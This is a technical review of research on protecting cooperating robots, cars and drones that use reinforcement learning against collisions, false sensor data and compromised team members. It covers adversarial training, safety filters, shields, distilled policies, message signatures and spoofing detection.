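The method was compared only with an ordinary policy, so the results don't show whether it works better than other robust training methods, or even better than adding random errors to positions during training.

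### Why an unavoidable crash teaches little

An adversary that is very good at causing crashes can be a poor one to train against. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) studied two cars with learned driving policies and a hostile car at a simulated T-junction. The two cars learned separately and did not communicate, so they were not a cooperative team, but they had to avoid each other as well as the hostile car.

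The researchers trained two versions of the hostile car. One earned most of its reward from collisions. The other earned no reward for collisions but extra reward for driving off the road, and its erratic driving still led the two learned cars to crash and leave the road too. They then retrained the learned cars against each version separately. The table gives each learned car's rate of collision with other cars, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 50 test runs.

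| Hostile car's behaviour | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks collisions | 0.19 and 0.10 | 0.26 and 0.39 |
| Drives off the road | 0.55 and 0.40 | 0.08 and 0.07 |

Retraining against the collision-seeking car made collisions more common, although the learned cars stayed on the road better. Retraining against the off-road car removed most of the collisions that car had caused. Each test used the same kind of hostile car as the retraining, so neither result shows how the learned cars would perform against a different kind.

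Sharif and Marijan explain that the cars running learned policies usually could not recover from the deliberate crashes, but the off-road car left them enough room to learn to avoid a collision.

The way reinforcement learning works supports this explanation. Many algorithms judge an action by its advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the expected future reward after action a and V is the average over the actions the policy might take. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If every action ends in a crash with the same penalty, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about what to do in that situation.

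At the warehouse junction, the east robot needs 3 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the north robot enters when the east robot is 3.5 m away, the east robot avoids a crash if it brakes immediately but not if it waits half a second, so it can learn to brake promptly. It can't learn this if the north robot enters when the east robot is only 2 m away, because even immediate braking is then too late.

A policy can still learn from an unavoidable crash if the penalty depends on impact speed. Braking from 2 m away would cut the east robot's speed at the junction from 2 to about 1.4 m/s, halving its kinetic energy. The robot can also learn from the crash about its earlier decisions, but it may learn to avoid the junction altogether. Adversaries used in training therefore need realistic physical limits, like those used in testing, and should mostly create conflicts that the team can survive.

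*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) follows this approach for a single simulated car. In one example, two other vehicles together narrow the space in front of it. Across the tests, the attacks mainly reduced the car's progress and its time to collision, and hardly affected how well it obeyed traffic rules. In several example scenes, the retrained car reacted earlier than the original and avoided the original's failures.

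### Attacks at critical moments

Training under constant interference can also work poorly, because the policy then sees too little normal traffic. CARRL, the method in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), limits the adversary to five attacks in a run of up to 30 steps. The adversary learns when to attack and what acceleration to provoke, and is rewarded only for collisions. The car's reward combines speed with a collision penalty.

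Attacks are rare, so most of the recorded experience is normal driving. CARRL stores attacked and normal steps separately and takes half of each training batch from the attacked ones. It also limits how much an altered observation can change the car's action. The car and the adversary take turns learning.

CARRL protects one vehicle, not a team. Wei and colleagues tested it on a simulated left turn across traffic, with these collision rates:

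| Largest alteration | CARRL | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 3.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 50.5% |
| 0.07 | 38.7% | 61.3% |

The increase between 0.05 and 0.07 shows how suddenly this protection can fail, so an assessor should ask for results for alterations larger than any the developer expects.

CARRL made the car more robust but also slower. Without an attack, the car averaged 10.98 m/s, about 15% slower than the 12.97 m/s averaged by a car trained with PPO, another standard algorithm. Neither car collided in those runs.

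The researchers also trained a version of CARRL against an adversary that could attack at every step. This version did worse than the original in normal traffic and under occasional attacks. Under constant attack, the original had about 27% fewer collisions but a slightly lower success rate.

Comparisons between such methods need care, because a competing method's poor result may partly reflect how well the researchers trained it. DARRL collided in 1.5% of attack-free runs in Fan and colleagues' study but in 18.3% in Wei and colleagues' study, although both studies used a left turn in the same simulator and the research groups overlap.

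### Three cooperating vehicles

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) trained three simulated vehicles to cross a junction together. The vehicles run the same policy and share information from their cameras, so one altered image can mislead all three.

The method adds a network that estimates future collision risk. During training, an attack alters the camera images to maximise the estimated risk. Training limits how far the altered images may change the vehicles' behaviour and penalises movement towards riskier situations. The penalty uses the mathematics of a control barrier function, but no separate component checks each action while the vehicles drive.

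The harder test added seven other vehicles. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs in which vehicles 1, 2 and 3 reached their goals, and compares the method with ERNIE, an existing robust training method for teams.

| Vehicles attacked | New method | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 / 76 / 80 | 81 / 74 / 68 |
| Vehicle 1 | 66 / 68 / 70 | 66 / 58 / 52 |
| Vehicle 2 | 58 / 64 / 70 | 66 / 58 / 52 |
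| Vehicle 3 | 70 / 66 / 56 | 60 / 60 / 50 |
| All three | 56 / 58 / 42 | 30 / 18 / 24 |

The advantage is clearest when the attack reaches every vehicle. With only 50 runs, a success rate near 56% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. When the attack reached only vehicle 1, the other two vehicles also succeeded less often, by 8 and 10 points.

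In an easier test without the other traffic, training against altered images raised success rates when all three vehicles were under attack. A version that estimated risk but lacked this training succeeded in 78%, 8% and 70% of runs, while the full method succeeded in 90%, 78% and 84%.

Failures in the study include collisions, leaving the lane and pointing too far from the road's direction, and collisions are not counted separately. Even without an attack, each vehicle failed in at least a fifth of runs, so the team is far from ready for the road. The attack altered only the camera images, and readings such as speed and lane position stayed accurate.

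Evidence from physical teams is rare. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) reports a test of policies trained in simulation on ten e-puck2 robots in a two-metre-square laboratory arena. With an adversary among them, robots trained with the paper's robust method gathered more reliably than robots trained by other methods. A team trained with MADDPG failed to gather at all, though it had done better in simulation. The experiment did not study collisions, but it supports testing a robust policy on hardware before relying on it.

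### Whether robustness carries over

A 2025 empirical study by Li and colleagues showed that robustness does not reliably carry over from one kind of disturbance to another, or from the whole team to a single member. Most of this evidence comes from teams with ordinary cooperative training, which developers had not deliberately trained for robustness. The study also points to two robust methods with the same problem. One trained members to withstand small disturbances of the whole team, but they failed when a single member faced a large one. The other prepared a team for hostile actions, but the team remained vulnerable to false observations.

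The training algorithm affected which weakness remained. Teams trained with MADDPG coped better with altered actions, probably because MADDPG adds random variation to actions throughout training. Teams trained with MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with altered observations. Teams that cooperated well under normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

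Basic training settings also affected robustness. Li and colleagues improved ERNIE's robustness by an average of 66% by choosing better settings, such as a higher learning rate for the critic. Giving every team member the same network often reduced robustness, possibly because an attack that works on one member then works on all of them.

An adversary that lowers the team's reward may still miss important weaknesses. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead attack the links between team members. They repeatedly divide the team into two groups, hide the readings that give one group the most information about the other, and alter actions so that the groups stop responding to each other. At the junction, this could mean hiding the north and west robots from the other two.

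Teams trained this way outperformed teams trained with earlier robust methods under a range of attacks and when some members were missing. The researchers illustrate the method with StarCraft battles, which provide no evidence about collisions. The finding is still useful for robot teams, since a robot that breaks down or loses its radio link also stops responding to the others.

A developer can train the policy against several kinds of adversary: hostile movements by each team member, false readings, false messages and missing members. This covers more cases than training against one kind, but the policy still needs separate tests with new adversaries.

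### Why it gives no guarantee

Adversarial training makes dangerous actions less likely in situations like those the team practised. It can't rule out a collision, because it doesn't check the action a robot is about to take. A safety filter checks actions at run time and can rule out collisions if its assumptions hold.

Some methods come with mathematical bounds, but these may say little about crashes. Zongo and colleagues prove that false observations reduce the expected value by at most

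(γR / (1 − γ)) · Q_max · √(2B),

where Q_max is the largest possible size of an action's estimated future reward and B measures how differently the policy acts on accurate and altered observations. With γ = 0.99, R = 0.35 and B = 0.01, the bound is about 4.9 Q_max. Two values between −Q_max and Q_max can never differ by more than 2 Q_max, so here the bound rules out nothing. Even a tight bound would limit only the average loss of reward, not the number of collisions.

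Ahmed certifies a policy by calculating how large an alteration would have to be before it could change a robot's preferred action. But the calculation applies to a version of the policy that averages its choices over many noisy copies of each observation, and the robots run the policy without that averaging. Even an action that stays the same under attack may be unsafe.

The protection is also limited to adversaries resembling those in training. In the drone study, each observation is false with probability R, independently of the others. At R = 0.35, the chance that ten in a row are false is about 1 in 36,000, so a drone soon receives an accurate position again. It would not if an attacker kept feeding it false positions. If the error grew slowly in one direction, each false position would also look plausible after the last. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink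 as attacks become more persistent. They did not model delayed or lost messages.

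## Placing a safety filter between the policy and the motors

Suppose the east robot's policy outputs a command to accelerate while the north robot is crossing the junction. A safety filter between the policy and the motors calculates that this could cause a collision and sends a braking command instead. The check works the same way whether the unsafe command came from poor training, a false reading or a backdoor, provided the filter itself receives correct data.

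### Masking, replacement and projection

A filter can change an action in several ways, which Xu and colleagues group into three types:

- Action masking removes unsafe options before the policy chooses. If the east robot can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and only braking is safe, the policy can choose only braking.
- Action replacement lets the policy choose freely, but substitutes an action prepared in advance if the choice is unsafe. The substitute is often full braking.
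- Action projection moves the proposed action to the nearest safe one. If the policy asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s² and anything up to 0.2 m/s² is safe, the robot accelerates at 0.2 m/s².

Researchers often call masking and replacement filters "shields". Masking suits policies that choose from a short list of actions, while projection suits those that output continuous values. Projection interferes least, but at every step it has to solve a small optimisation problem to find which of the actions that meet a safety condition is closest to the policy's proposal.

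### The control barrier condition

That safety condition usually comes from a control barrier function, a measure h of the safety margin. For two robots, h could be the distance between their outlines minus a required clearance. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ) h(sₜ),

where λ is the largest fraction of the margin that the robots may use up in one step. If λ is 0.2 and the margin is 10 m, at least 8 m must remain after the next step, then 6.4 m, then about 5.1 m. The margin can keep shrinking but never falls below zero, so the robots never touch. A larger λ lets them approach each other faster and makes the filter intervene later.

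This guarantee requires the filter to find an action that meets the condition at every step. With limited brakes, there may not be one.

### How a one-step check can run out of safe actions

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a stopped vehicle. Its filter runs every 0.1 s with λ at 0.2, and its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s². The car covers 1 m per step, so the filter lets it keep its speed as long as 20% of the margin is at least 1 m, which holds until the margin falls to 5 m.

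One step later, 4 m remain and the car may cover only 0.8 m in the next step. It would have to slow to 8 m/s immediately, but full braking for 0.1 s only brings it down to 9.4 m/s, so no available action meets the condition. The car needed 8.3 m to stop, so the crash was already unavoidable when the filter first required braking. If the car brakes fully with 4 m left, it hits the stopped vehicle at about 7 m/s.

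A smaller λ makes the filter intervene earlier. In this example, the car can always meet the condition if λ is at most 0.06, but even at 0.06 it has to start braking 16.7 m away, twice its stopping distance. At 20 m/s, λ could be no higher than 0.03. An engineer who sets λ for high speeds therefore makes the filter needlessly cautious at low speeds.

In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out that not every measure of safety margin works as a control barrier function when a machine's controls are limited, and that valid functions are hard to construct. In *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) note that checking only one step ahead lets robots come very close to the safety limit, where a sensing error or a slow response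 can cause a collision.

### The Backup-Horizon filter

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues published a filter that looks far enough ahead to avoid running out of safe actions. The Backup-Horizon filter asks whether every vehicle could still brake to a standstill without a collision after the proposed action. At each step, it does the following:

1. It predicts where each vehicle would go if it braked as hard as possible from now on while steering along the centre of its route.
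2. It finds the smallest margin that would occur before all the vehicles had stopped. This is the backup value B.
3. It repeats the prediction for the case in which the vehicle first carries out the proposed action and then brakes.
4. It accepts the action only if the new backup value is at least (1 − λ)B. Otherwise it looks for the closest action that passes.

Suppose the car in the earlier example is 12 m from the stopped vehicle. It needs 8.3 m to stop, so B is about 3.7 m, ignoring the required clearance. With λ at 0.2, B must be at least 2.9 m after the next step. If the car kept its speed, it would be 11 m away and still need 8.3 m to stop, so B would be only 2.7 m. The filter therefore makes it brake gently, at about 1.6 m/s², while it still has room to stop.

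Full braking always passes the test, because if all the vehicles start to brake, they carry out the stop that the filter has already predicted, and the smallest margin cannot shrink. A vehicle that starts in a safe state therefore always has at least one permitted action, a property called recursive feasibility.

Two vehicles must also split the responsibility for staying apart, because each chooses its action without knowing the other's. Both broadcast their states and routes once per step, and each predicts how both would brake. Suppose the predicted outlines come no closer than 3.1 m and the required clearance is 0.1 m, so the backup value is 3 m. With λ at 0.5, 1.5 m must remain, so the two vehicles together may use up 1.5 m.

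The filter gives vehicle i this share of the amount:

(fᵢ + ℓ) / (fᵢ + fⱼ + 2ℓ),

where fᵢ is how far ahead of vehicle i the other vehicle is (zero if it is behind), fⱼ is the same for vehicle j, and ℓ is a vehicle length of 4.6 m. If j is 10 m ahead of i, the share of i is 76%, or 1.14 m, and the share of j is 0.36 m. The follower gets more because it is the one closing the gap. Any split works as long as the shares add up to the whole.

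### What the filter achieved in simulation

Xu and colleagues tested different filters on ten policies from early in training, when the policies still crashed often, using simulated copies of a real roundabout and a real junction in Aachen, Germany. They ran each filter 60 times for one simulated minute, with 16 vehicles on the roundabout or 12 at the junction.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that reached a state without a guaranteed safe stop | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
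|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | Not applicable | 0.87 |
| One-step check with exact vehicle outlines | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | Not reported | 0.91 |
| Best of the other one-step filters | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | Not reported | 1.12 |
| Replacement by full braking | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup-Horizon check with a simpler equal split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Backup-Horizon filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

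Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which no action met the filter's condition. Replacing unsafe actions with full braking was as safe as the Backup-Horizon filter, but it triggered full braking about 20 times as often. The simpler split lost its guarantee in four runs because it limits each vehicle on the assumption that the other will brake as predicted. When both vehicles deviate from their predictions at once, their combined movement can exceed the permitted amount.

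The filter did not slow traffic. More vehicles reached their exits with it than without it, since crashes take vehicles out of traffic. The filter took 12.6 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available.

The researchers then used recordings of 1,264 human-driven cars and vans that together covered 115 km on the same roundabout. They replaced each recorded vehicle with a simulated one that entered at the same time and speed and followed the same route under a filtered policy. None of the simulated vehicles collided. Their median travel time was 10.3 s, 14% below the human drivers' 12.0 s.

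The simulated traffic followed the pattern in the recordings but included no human drivers, and the researchers left out any period with pedestrians or other road users. The test therefore shows how well the vehicles cooperate but provides no evidence about what happens when one doesn't.

Most of the time saved also depends on that cooperation. The filter doesn't enforce right of way, so a vehicle may enter the roundabout whenever every vehicle could still stop. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle when it was 3.89 s away, while filtered vehicles had the same chance at 1.39 s. The filtered vehicles also kept smaller gaps and drove more jerkily.

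### When a vehicle reports a false position or does not brake

The proof behind the filter assumes that every vehicle cooperates and shares its true state, route and physical limits without delay. It also assumes that the vehicles move exactly as a simplified model predicts, and it covers only the instants at which the filter runs. For two vehicles, the argument has three steps:

1. Both vehicles calculate the same predictions from the same data, so they agree on how much margin they may use up.
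2. Each keeps within its own share, so together they leave at least the required margin.
3. They can therefore still stop safely after the next step, and the argument repeats.

In the first example, a car reports a false position. Car A is driving at 10 m/s, 9 m behind car B, which has stopped but reports itself 2 m further ahead. A needs 8.3 m to stop, so it has 0.7 m to spare, but its filter calculates 2.7 m and can let it hold its speed for another step. A is then 8 m from B and can't avoid hitting it. The filter is still set to stop A 0.1 m short of B's reported position. That stopping point is 1.9 m beyond B's real bumper, so if A brakes as late as the filter allows, it hits B at about 4.8 m/s.

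The last two steps of the proof still hold for the reported positions, but they no longer establish anything about the real ones. If B sends false data to others while its own filter uses the true data, the first step also fails, because the two cars calculate different margins. If a false satellite signal has misled B too, both cars use the same wrong figures, so comparing their calculations would not reveal the error.

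Engineers can allow for ordinary position errors by widening the required clearance. If each car's position could be wrong by 2 m, two cars would have to stay 4.1 m apart, and cars in neighbouring lanes could no longer pass each other. Li, Sun and colleagues note that the surroundings limit the width of this buffer and that a wide buffer makes robots' paths oscillate.

Now suppose B reports its position truthfully but doesn't brake. B is moving at 10 m/s and is 9 m from the point where A wants to cross its path. B could stop in 8.3 m, so the predicted stop is 0.7 m short of that point, and A's filter can let A enter. But B keeps its speed, and one step later it is 8 m away and can no longer stop in time.

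The first step of the proof holds because both cars used true data. The second fails because B exceeded its share, so the third fails too. A's filter may have no action that meets the condition. Its fallback is to brake to a stop, which could leave A in B's path. Accelerating out of the way might be safer, but the fallback does not allow it.

A similar situation arose in the test with recorded traffic. One vehicle entered the roundabout just ahead of another, which braked from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to make room. A hostile vehicle in the second one's place could have caused a collision by not braking.

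The filter handles a leader that brakes suddenly much better, because its prediction already includes the leader's hardest braking. The leader would have to lie about its braking limit to cause trouble. If it claims a limit of 6 m/s² but can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop from 50 km/h in 4 m less than the filter predicts. Old data have a similar effect, since a vehicle at that speed moves 1.4 m during a delay of 0.1 s.

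A corrupted policy is less dangerous than a corrupted vehicle because the proof covers any policy. Even a policy with a backdoor can't cause a crash as long as every vehicle's filter works and receives true data. But an adversary who can send commands straight to the motors bypasses the filter, so an assessor should ask which computer runs the filter, who can change its software, and whether any command can reach the motors without passing through it.

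Xu and colleagues tested only in simulation and did not include a hostile vehicle. They leave pedestrians, human drivers and laboratory trials to future work.

### Assuming the worst of a neighbour

A filter can also protect a vehicle without its neighbour's help. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, calculate the closest distance that two aircraft will reach under two assumptions:

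- V is the closest distance if both do their best to stay apart.
- V_worst is the closest distance if one does its best to stay apart and the other does its worst.

A cooperative filter keeps V above the required separation. A worst-case filter keeps V_worst above it, so it allows only actions that are safe whatever the neighbour does within its physical limits. That would deal with the car that didn't brake but not with the false position, because the calculation still starts from where the neighbour appears to be.

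Assuming the worst case requires a lot of space. For simulated air taxis with a required separation of 2,200 feet (671 m), a neighbour could force a violation from up to 4,600 feet (1,402 m) away. For small Crazyflie drones, the required separation was 0.5 m and a neighbour could force a violation from up to 1.0 m away. Doubling the distance around each aircraft quadruples the area it has to keep clear.

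Using the cooperative filter normally and the worst-case one only for a suspected member would not save space. The team would need the larger distances before any suspicion arose, because a drone flying 0.7 m from a neighbour may already have no action that is safe against everything the neighbour could do.

### Layered safety

Several neighbours create a further problem, even if they all cooperate. Suppose the east robot can avoid the north robot only by braking, and can avoid a robot close behind it only by not braking. Each pair could stay apart if the third robot were absent, but the three together can't. Researchers call this a "leaky corner", and Choi and colleagues simulate one in which three air taxis all try to avoid a collision but still come too close.

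An aircraft can provably keep its separation from every neighbour if at most one of them is inside the conflict range, the distance within which a worst-case neighbour could force a violation. The aircraft cooperates with that neighbour, and the others are far enough away that nothing the aircraft does can endanger them. The proof covers only that aircraft's own encounters and does not rule out conflicts among its neighbours.

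The layered method turns this into three parts:

1. In training, the policy loses reward when two or more neighbours are within the conflict range and getting closer. It learns to avoid crowding before the filter has to act.
2. During operation, each aircraft picks out the neighbour that poses the most urgent threat.
3. A cooperative filter adjusts the action to avoid that neighbour.

The method uses the worst-case calculation to decide when the airspace is too crowded, but its filter still relies on the vehicles cooperating, and its formal guarantee covers only pairs of vehicles.

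With eight simulated drones, the layered method had no near-collisions, while an earlier barrier filter had them in 8.8% of recorded time steps. Simulated air taxis are harder to protect because they must fly at 30 m/s or faster, so they cannot stop.

| Air-taxi scenario | Measure | Policy trained without the filter or the crowding penalty | Layered method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight routes merging into one | Time steps with a near-collision | 0.055% | 0.021% |
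| Eight routes merging into one | Average travel time | 676 s | 451 s |
| Two routes crossing | Time steps with a near-collision | 0.058% | 0.056% |
| Two routes crossing | Average travel time | 987 s | 661 s |

In the crossing scenario, the method mainly saved time and hardly improved safety. The researchers also flew three Crazyflie drones through shared waypoints in a laboratory. The drones finished in 12.95 s with the method. With a policy trained without the filter, they took 25.29 s because one drone missed a waypoint and had to fly a second pass. The flights did not test onboard sensing, since a motion-capture system supplied accurate positions. One laptop ran all three policies.

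### Contracts between team members

Besides taking up space, the worst-case assumption can stop a team from working at all. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows this with an example that fits the warehouse junction.

Suppose the north and east robots can each go or wait, and the only unsafe combination is for both to go. A mask that has to be safe whatever the other robot does must stop each robot from going, because going is safe only if the other waits. Both robots then wait forever, although three of the four combinations are safe.

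A contract solves this by giving each robot a promise to keep. If the east robot promises to wait, the north robot's mask can allow it to go. The promises are rules about behaviour over time, such as "never leave this door while a teammate is inside". Before training, a program searches through possible sets of promises and certifies those that meet two requirements:

1. If every member keeps its promise, the team stays safe.
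2. From the starting state, every member always has at least one permitted action, and any combination of permitted actions leads to another state in which this is true.

The robots can then keep the guarantee without exchanging messages during a run, as long as each can work out its own mask from what it observes. Between runs, a learning program chooses among the certified contracts based on how much reward the team earns under each.

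Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six small simulated worlds. In three of them, including a warehouse, no set of worst-case masks could meet the safety rule, but contracts made a shielded team possible in all three. Where ordinary shields worked, contracts raised the reward close to that of a centrally controlled team.

The warehouse rule required an empty robot to move out of the way of one carrying a requested shelf, and did not address collisions. Another of the six worlds, a line of three cars, is closer to the subject here. Each following car could brake, coast or accelerate, and had to stay between 0 and 20 m behind the car in front. The program considered 12,001 sets of promises for this line and certified 22.

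The contract covered only the two followers, so the shield had to be safe against anything the lead car could do in the model. This is sensible on a road, where the car in front may not belong to the team. However, the safety guarantee covers only behaviour that the model includes.

The guarantee ends if a member breaks its promise. If the east robot promised to wait but drives into the junction, the north robot can still go, because its mask doesn't check whether the east robot is keeping its promise.

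### What each filter assumes and what it costs

None of these filters was tested against a hostile team member, so the table compares only their design assumptions.

| Filter | What it assumes about other members | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backup-Horizon | They send true data without delay and keep within their shares | Jerky motion; every vehicle needs the filter and a reliable link |
| Worst-case neighbour | Their apparent positions are true, but they may do anything physically possible | About twice the separation in the air-taxi and drone examples; risk of deadlock |
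| Layered safety | Pairs cooperate, and members avoid crowding | No guarantee for groups of three or more |
| Worst-case masks | They may take any available action | Loss of useful joint actions; impossible to build in three of the six worlds |
| Contract-based shields | They keep their promises | A long search beforehand, in a small model of the world |

Only the two worst-case designs still protect a healthy team member when another refuses to cooperate, and both make ordinary work slower or impossible. An adversary could exploit this by holding a robot near the junction, forcing the others to keep waiting. This would cause a stoppage instead of the crash that might otherwise have happened, which is usually better for robots that can wait safely.

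Cooperative filters can cause deadlock too. Because a filter makes the smallest change to the current action, it may keep two robots face to face, with each correctly prevented from moving forward. Li, Sun and colleagues report that deadlocks arise when robots have symmetrical starting points and goals, and that giving the robots different controller settings isn't enough to prevent deadlock. Many methods also detect a deadlock only after the robots have stopped. Four robots that reach the junction together would need a rule for which goes first, and a tester should include that situation.

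### Policies trained to work without the filter

A filter that handles a whole team at once slows down as the team grows, because the number of robot pairs rises with the square of the team's size. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that such a filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step for 20 robots, a third of the time available. Their policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot at any team size. In November 2026 they proposed using the filter only during training, and teaching the policy to behave as if the filter were still there.

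Switching the filter off after training does not work. When the researchers trained a simulated team under the filter with a standard algorithm and then removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of runs. The filter had corrected every dangerous action before it could cause harm, so the policy could learn that such actions were harmless. Training also included hardly any near-collisions, because the filter prevented them.

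Their method deals with both problems. The policy learns only from the filtered actions that the robots carried out. The researchers also generate artificial situations in which robots are about to collide, run the filter on them, and train the policy to copy the filter's output, which is called distillation.

The finished policy uses only what each robot senses nearby. It had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs, of which 600 had only a single robot among obstacles and 1,200 had teams of three. A policy trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but it collided in 3.3% of runs with 20 robots starting from random positions. In 17 of 18 laboratory flights with teams of three or five Crazyflie drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

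These are good results for a policy without a filter, but a distilled policy is safe only if it has learned to imitate the filter in the situations it will meet. A run-time filter's guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy learned.

Gadipudi and colleagues express this as a limit on the probability of a collision at each step:

P(collision) ≤ C · E[ν²] / (αρ)².

- ν measures how far the policy's action breaks the filter's condition, and E[ν²] is its average square in the training situations.
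- α sets how quickly the filter lets the margin shrink.
- ρ is the safety margin that the robots have to use up before they touch.
- C is the largest factor by which the deployed team could meet any kind of situation more often than the training did.

A hostile member can make C very large. If it can always steer the team into a situation that made up one in 10,000 training examples, C is at least 10,000, and the limit is likely to exceed 100%, which rules out nothing. A filter with a valid guarantee would check the action in that situation just as it would in a common one.

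The limit is loose even without an adversary. For one simulated team, the published figures imply a limit of at least about 0.7% per step. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the limits add up to far more than 100%, although that team rarely collided. The formula also applies only to robots that can change their velocity instantly. For robots with limited acceleration, including the drones, the researchers rely on measured collision rates.

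The formula is more useful as a guide to training. Across 75 policies, those that imitated the filter more closely generally had fewer collisions. The researchers also prove that two robots can't collide if each keeps its actions close enough to its half of the filter's condition. Like the Backup-Horizon proof, this result depends on cooperation, and the researchers did not test a hostile robot.

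DGPPO, a method from Zhang, So and colleagues, is another way to train a policy that runs without a filter. It learns a control barrier function and the policy together, so engineers can use it without an accurate model of how the robots move. When Choi and colleagues tested it, near-collisions rose from 0.04% of time steps with four simulated drones to 9.1% with eight in a more crowded layout. A learned barrier that works for one team size may therefore need retesting for another.

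Removing the filter has one security advantage. The Backup-Horizon filter depends on a broadcast from every vehicle, which an adversary could alter, while the distilled policy needs no messages from other robots. An adversary could still attack the robots' own sensors.

Developers can get much of the benefit of this training while keeping the filter. Xu and colleagues continued training their unsafe policies with the Backup-Horizon filter in place and penalised them whenever it intervened. The retrained policies had 0.04 collisions per km without the filter, down from 0.89. With the filter in place, they had no collisions during training, and it changed 6.1% of their actions, compared with 13.7% before.

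## Checking messages, isolating suspect members and stopping safely

A safety filter that receives a false position can approve an action that causes a crash. A team therefore needs a way to detect false data and a plan for handling the member that sent it.

### What a signature proves

Vehicles that broadcast their positions can sign each message. IEEE 1609.2, a security standard for radio messages between vehicles, uses certificates for this:

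1. A trusted authority gives each vehicle a certificate, which links a public key to the kinds of message the vehicle may send.
2. The vehicle signs each message with the matching private key, which it keeps secret.
3. The receiver checks the certificate with the authority's public key and the signature with the vehicle's public key. If anyone has changed the message since the vehicle signed it, the check fails.

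A valid signature shows that the message came from the certificate's holder and that nobody altered it on the way. This protects against outsiders, but the message can still be false.

Suppose an adversary takes over the west robot's computer and makes it report a position 2 m too far back. The robot signs the report with its genuine key, so the other three robots accept it. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts any robot whose secret key the adversary has stolen as hostile. A healthy robot can also sign false data if someone has spoofed its sensors. The authority can revoke a certificate, but *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that the revocation takes time to spread, and the other members still accept the sender's messages until it reaches them.

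Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated attacks by authorised vehicles in city traffic. Of 1,870 vehicles, 374 sent false messages and 150 others used hand-written rules to adjust their speed to the messages they received. False reports of speed and motion raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105. In one case, a stationary car reported that it was moving at 46 m/s. The car behind accelerated and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s.

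The simulation switched off the normal safe-speed check while the 150 vehicles followed these commands, so they had no backup protection. It also ran each attack only once. Four of the nine groups of attacks ended with slightly fewer collisions than normal traffic, so small differences probably mean little, but an increase of 39 collisions is harder to attribute to chance.

### Checking a report against physics, sensors and neighbours

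A receiver can test whether a report is physically possible. If a member reports position p and speed v, then after a time Δ its next position should satisfy

|p(t + Δ) − p(t) − vΔ| ≤ ½aΔ² + 2e,

where a is the hardest it can accelerate or brake and e is the normal position error. For a warehouse robot that reports every 0.2 s, with a at 1 m/s² and e at 0.1 m, the limit is 0.22 m. A sudden 2 m jump fails the test. So would the stationary car's second message, unless it had also invented a position 46 m further on.

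An error that grows at 0.1 m/s passes the check because it adds only 0.02 m per report, but it reaches 2 m after 20 seconds. An adversary that invents a complete, physically possible path also passes.

A second sensor can catch false position reports. If the north robot's laser measures 3 m to the west robot and their reported positions are 5 m apart, one of the reports is wrong. But the check doesn't work when a shelf or lorry blocks the sensor's view, which is when members depend on messages most.

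Distance checks also miss an error that all members share. If a false satellite signal moves every drone's reported position 10 m east, the distances between those positions stay the same. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) rebuilt a detector of this kind in simulation. The detector flagged a slow shared shift only 1.7% of the time, less often than its 5% false-alarm setting. Such a shift can take the whole formation into a building or over a crowd, though it doesn't by itself push drones into one another.

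To notice a shared shift, the team needs something that doesn't rely on the satellite signal, such as a fixed beacon or a camera that recognises landmarks. These references can drift as well. In Park and Yoo's simulation, the slowest shift the detector could find was about

2.66γ + 1.3 cm/s,

where γ is the reference's own worst drift. With a drift of 1 cm/s, the attacker could move the formation at just under 4 cm/s without an alarm, or almost 12 m in five minutes. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes a test on the raw satellite measurements instead. It works better for spread-out swarms: in simulation, a 300 m swarm gave about 123 times as much evidence as a 90 m one.

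Members can also compare their observations of a suspect. *SwarmRaft* (2025) uses neighbours' reports to correct false drone positions in simulation, and its tests assume an honest majority, with at least 2f + 1 drones for f faulty ones. The honest robots among the four at the junction could outvote one liar but not two. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) considers hostile robots that back up one another's false reports, so agreement between two members is weak evidence if one intrusion could have reached both.

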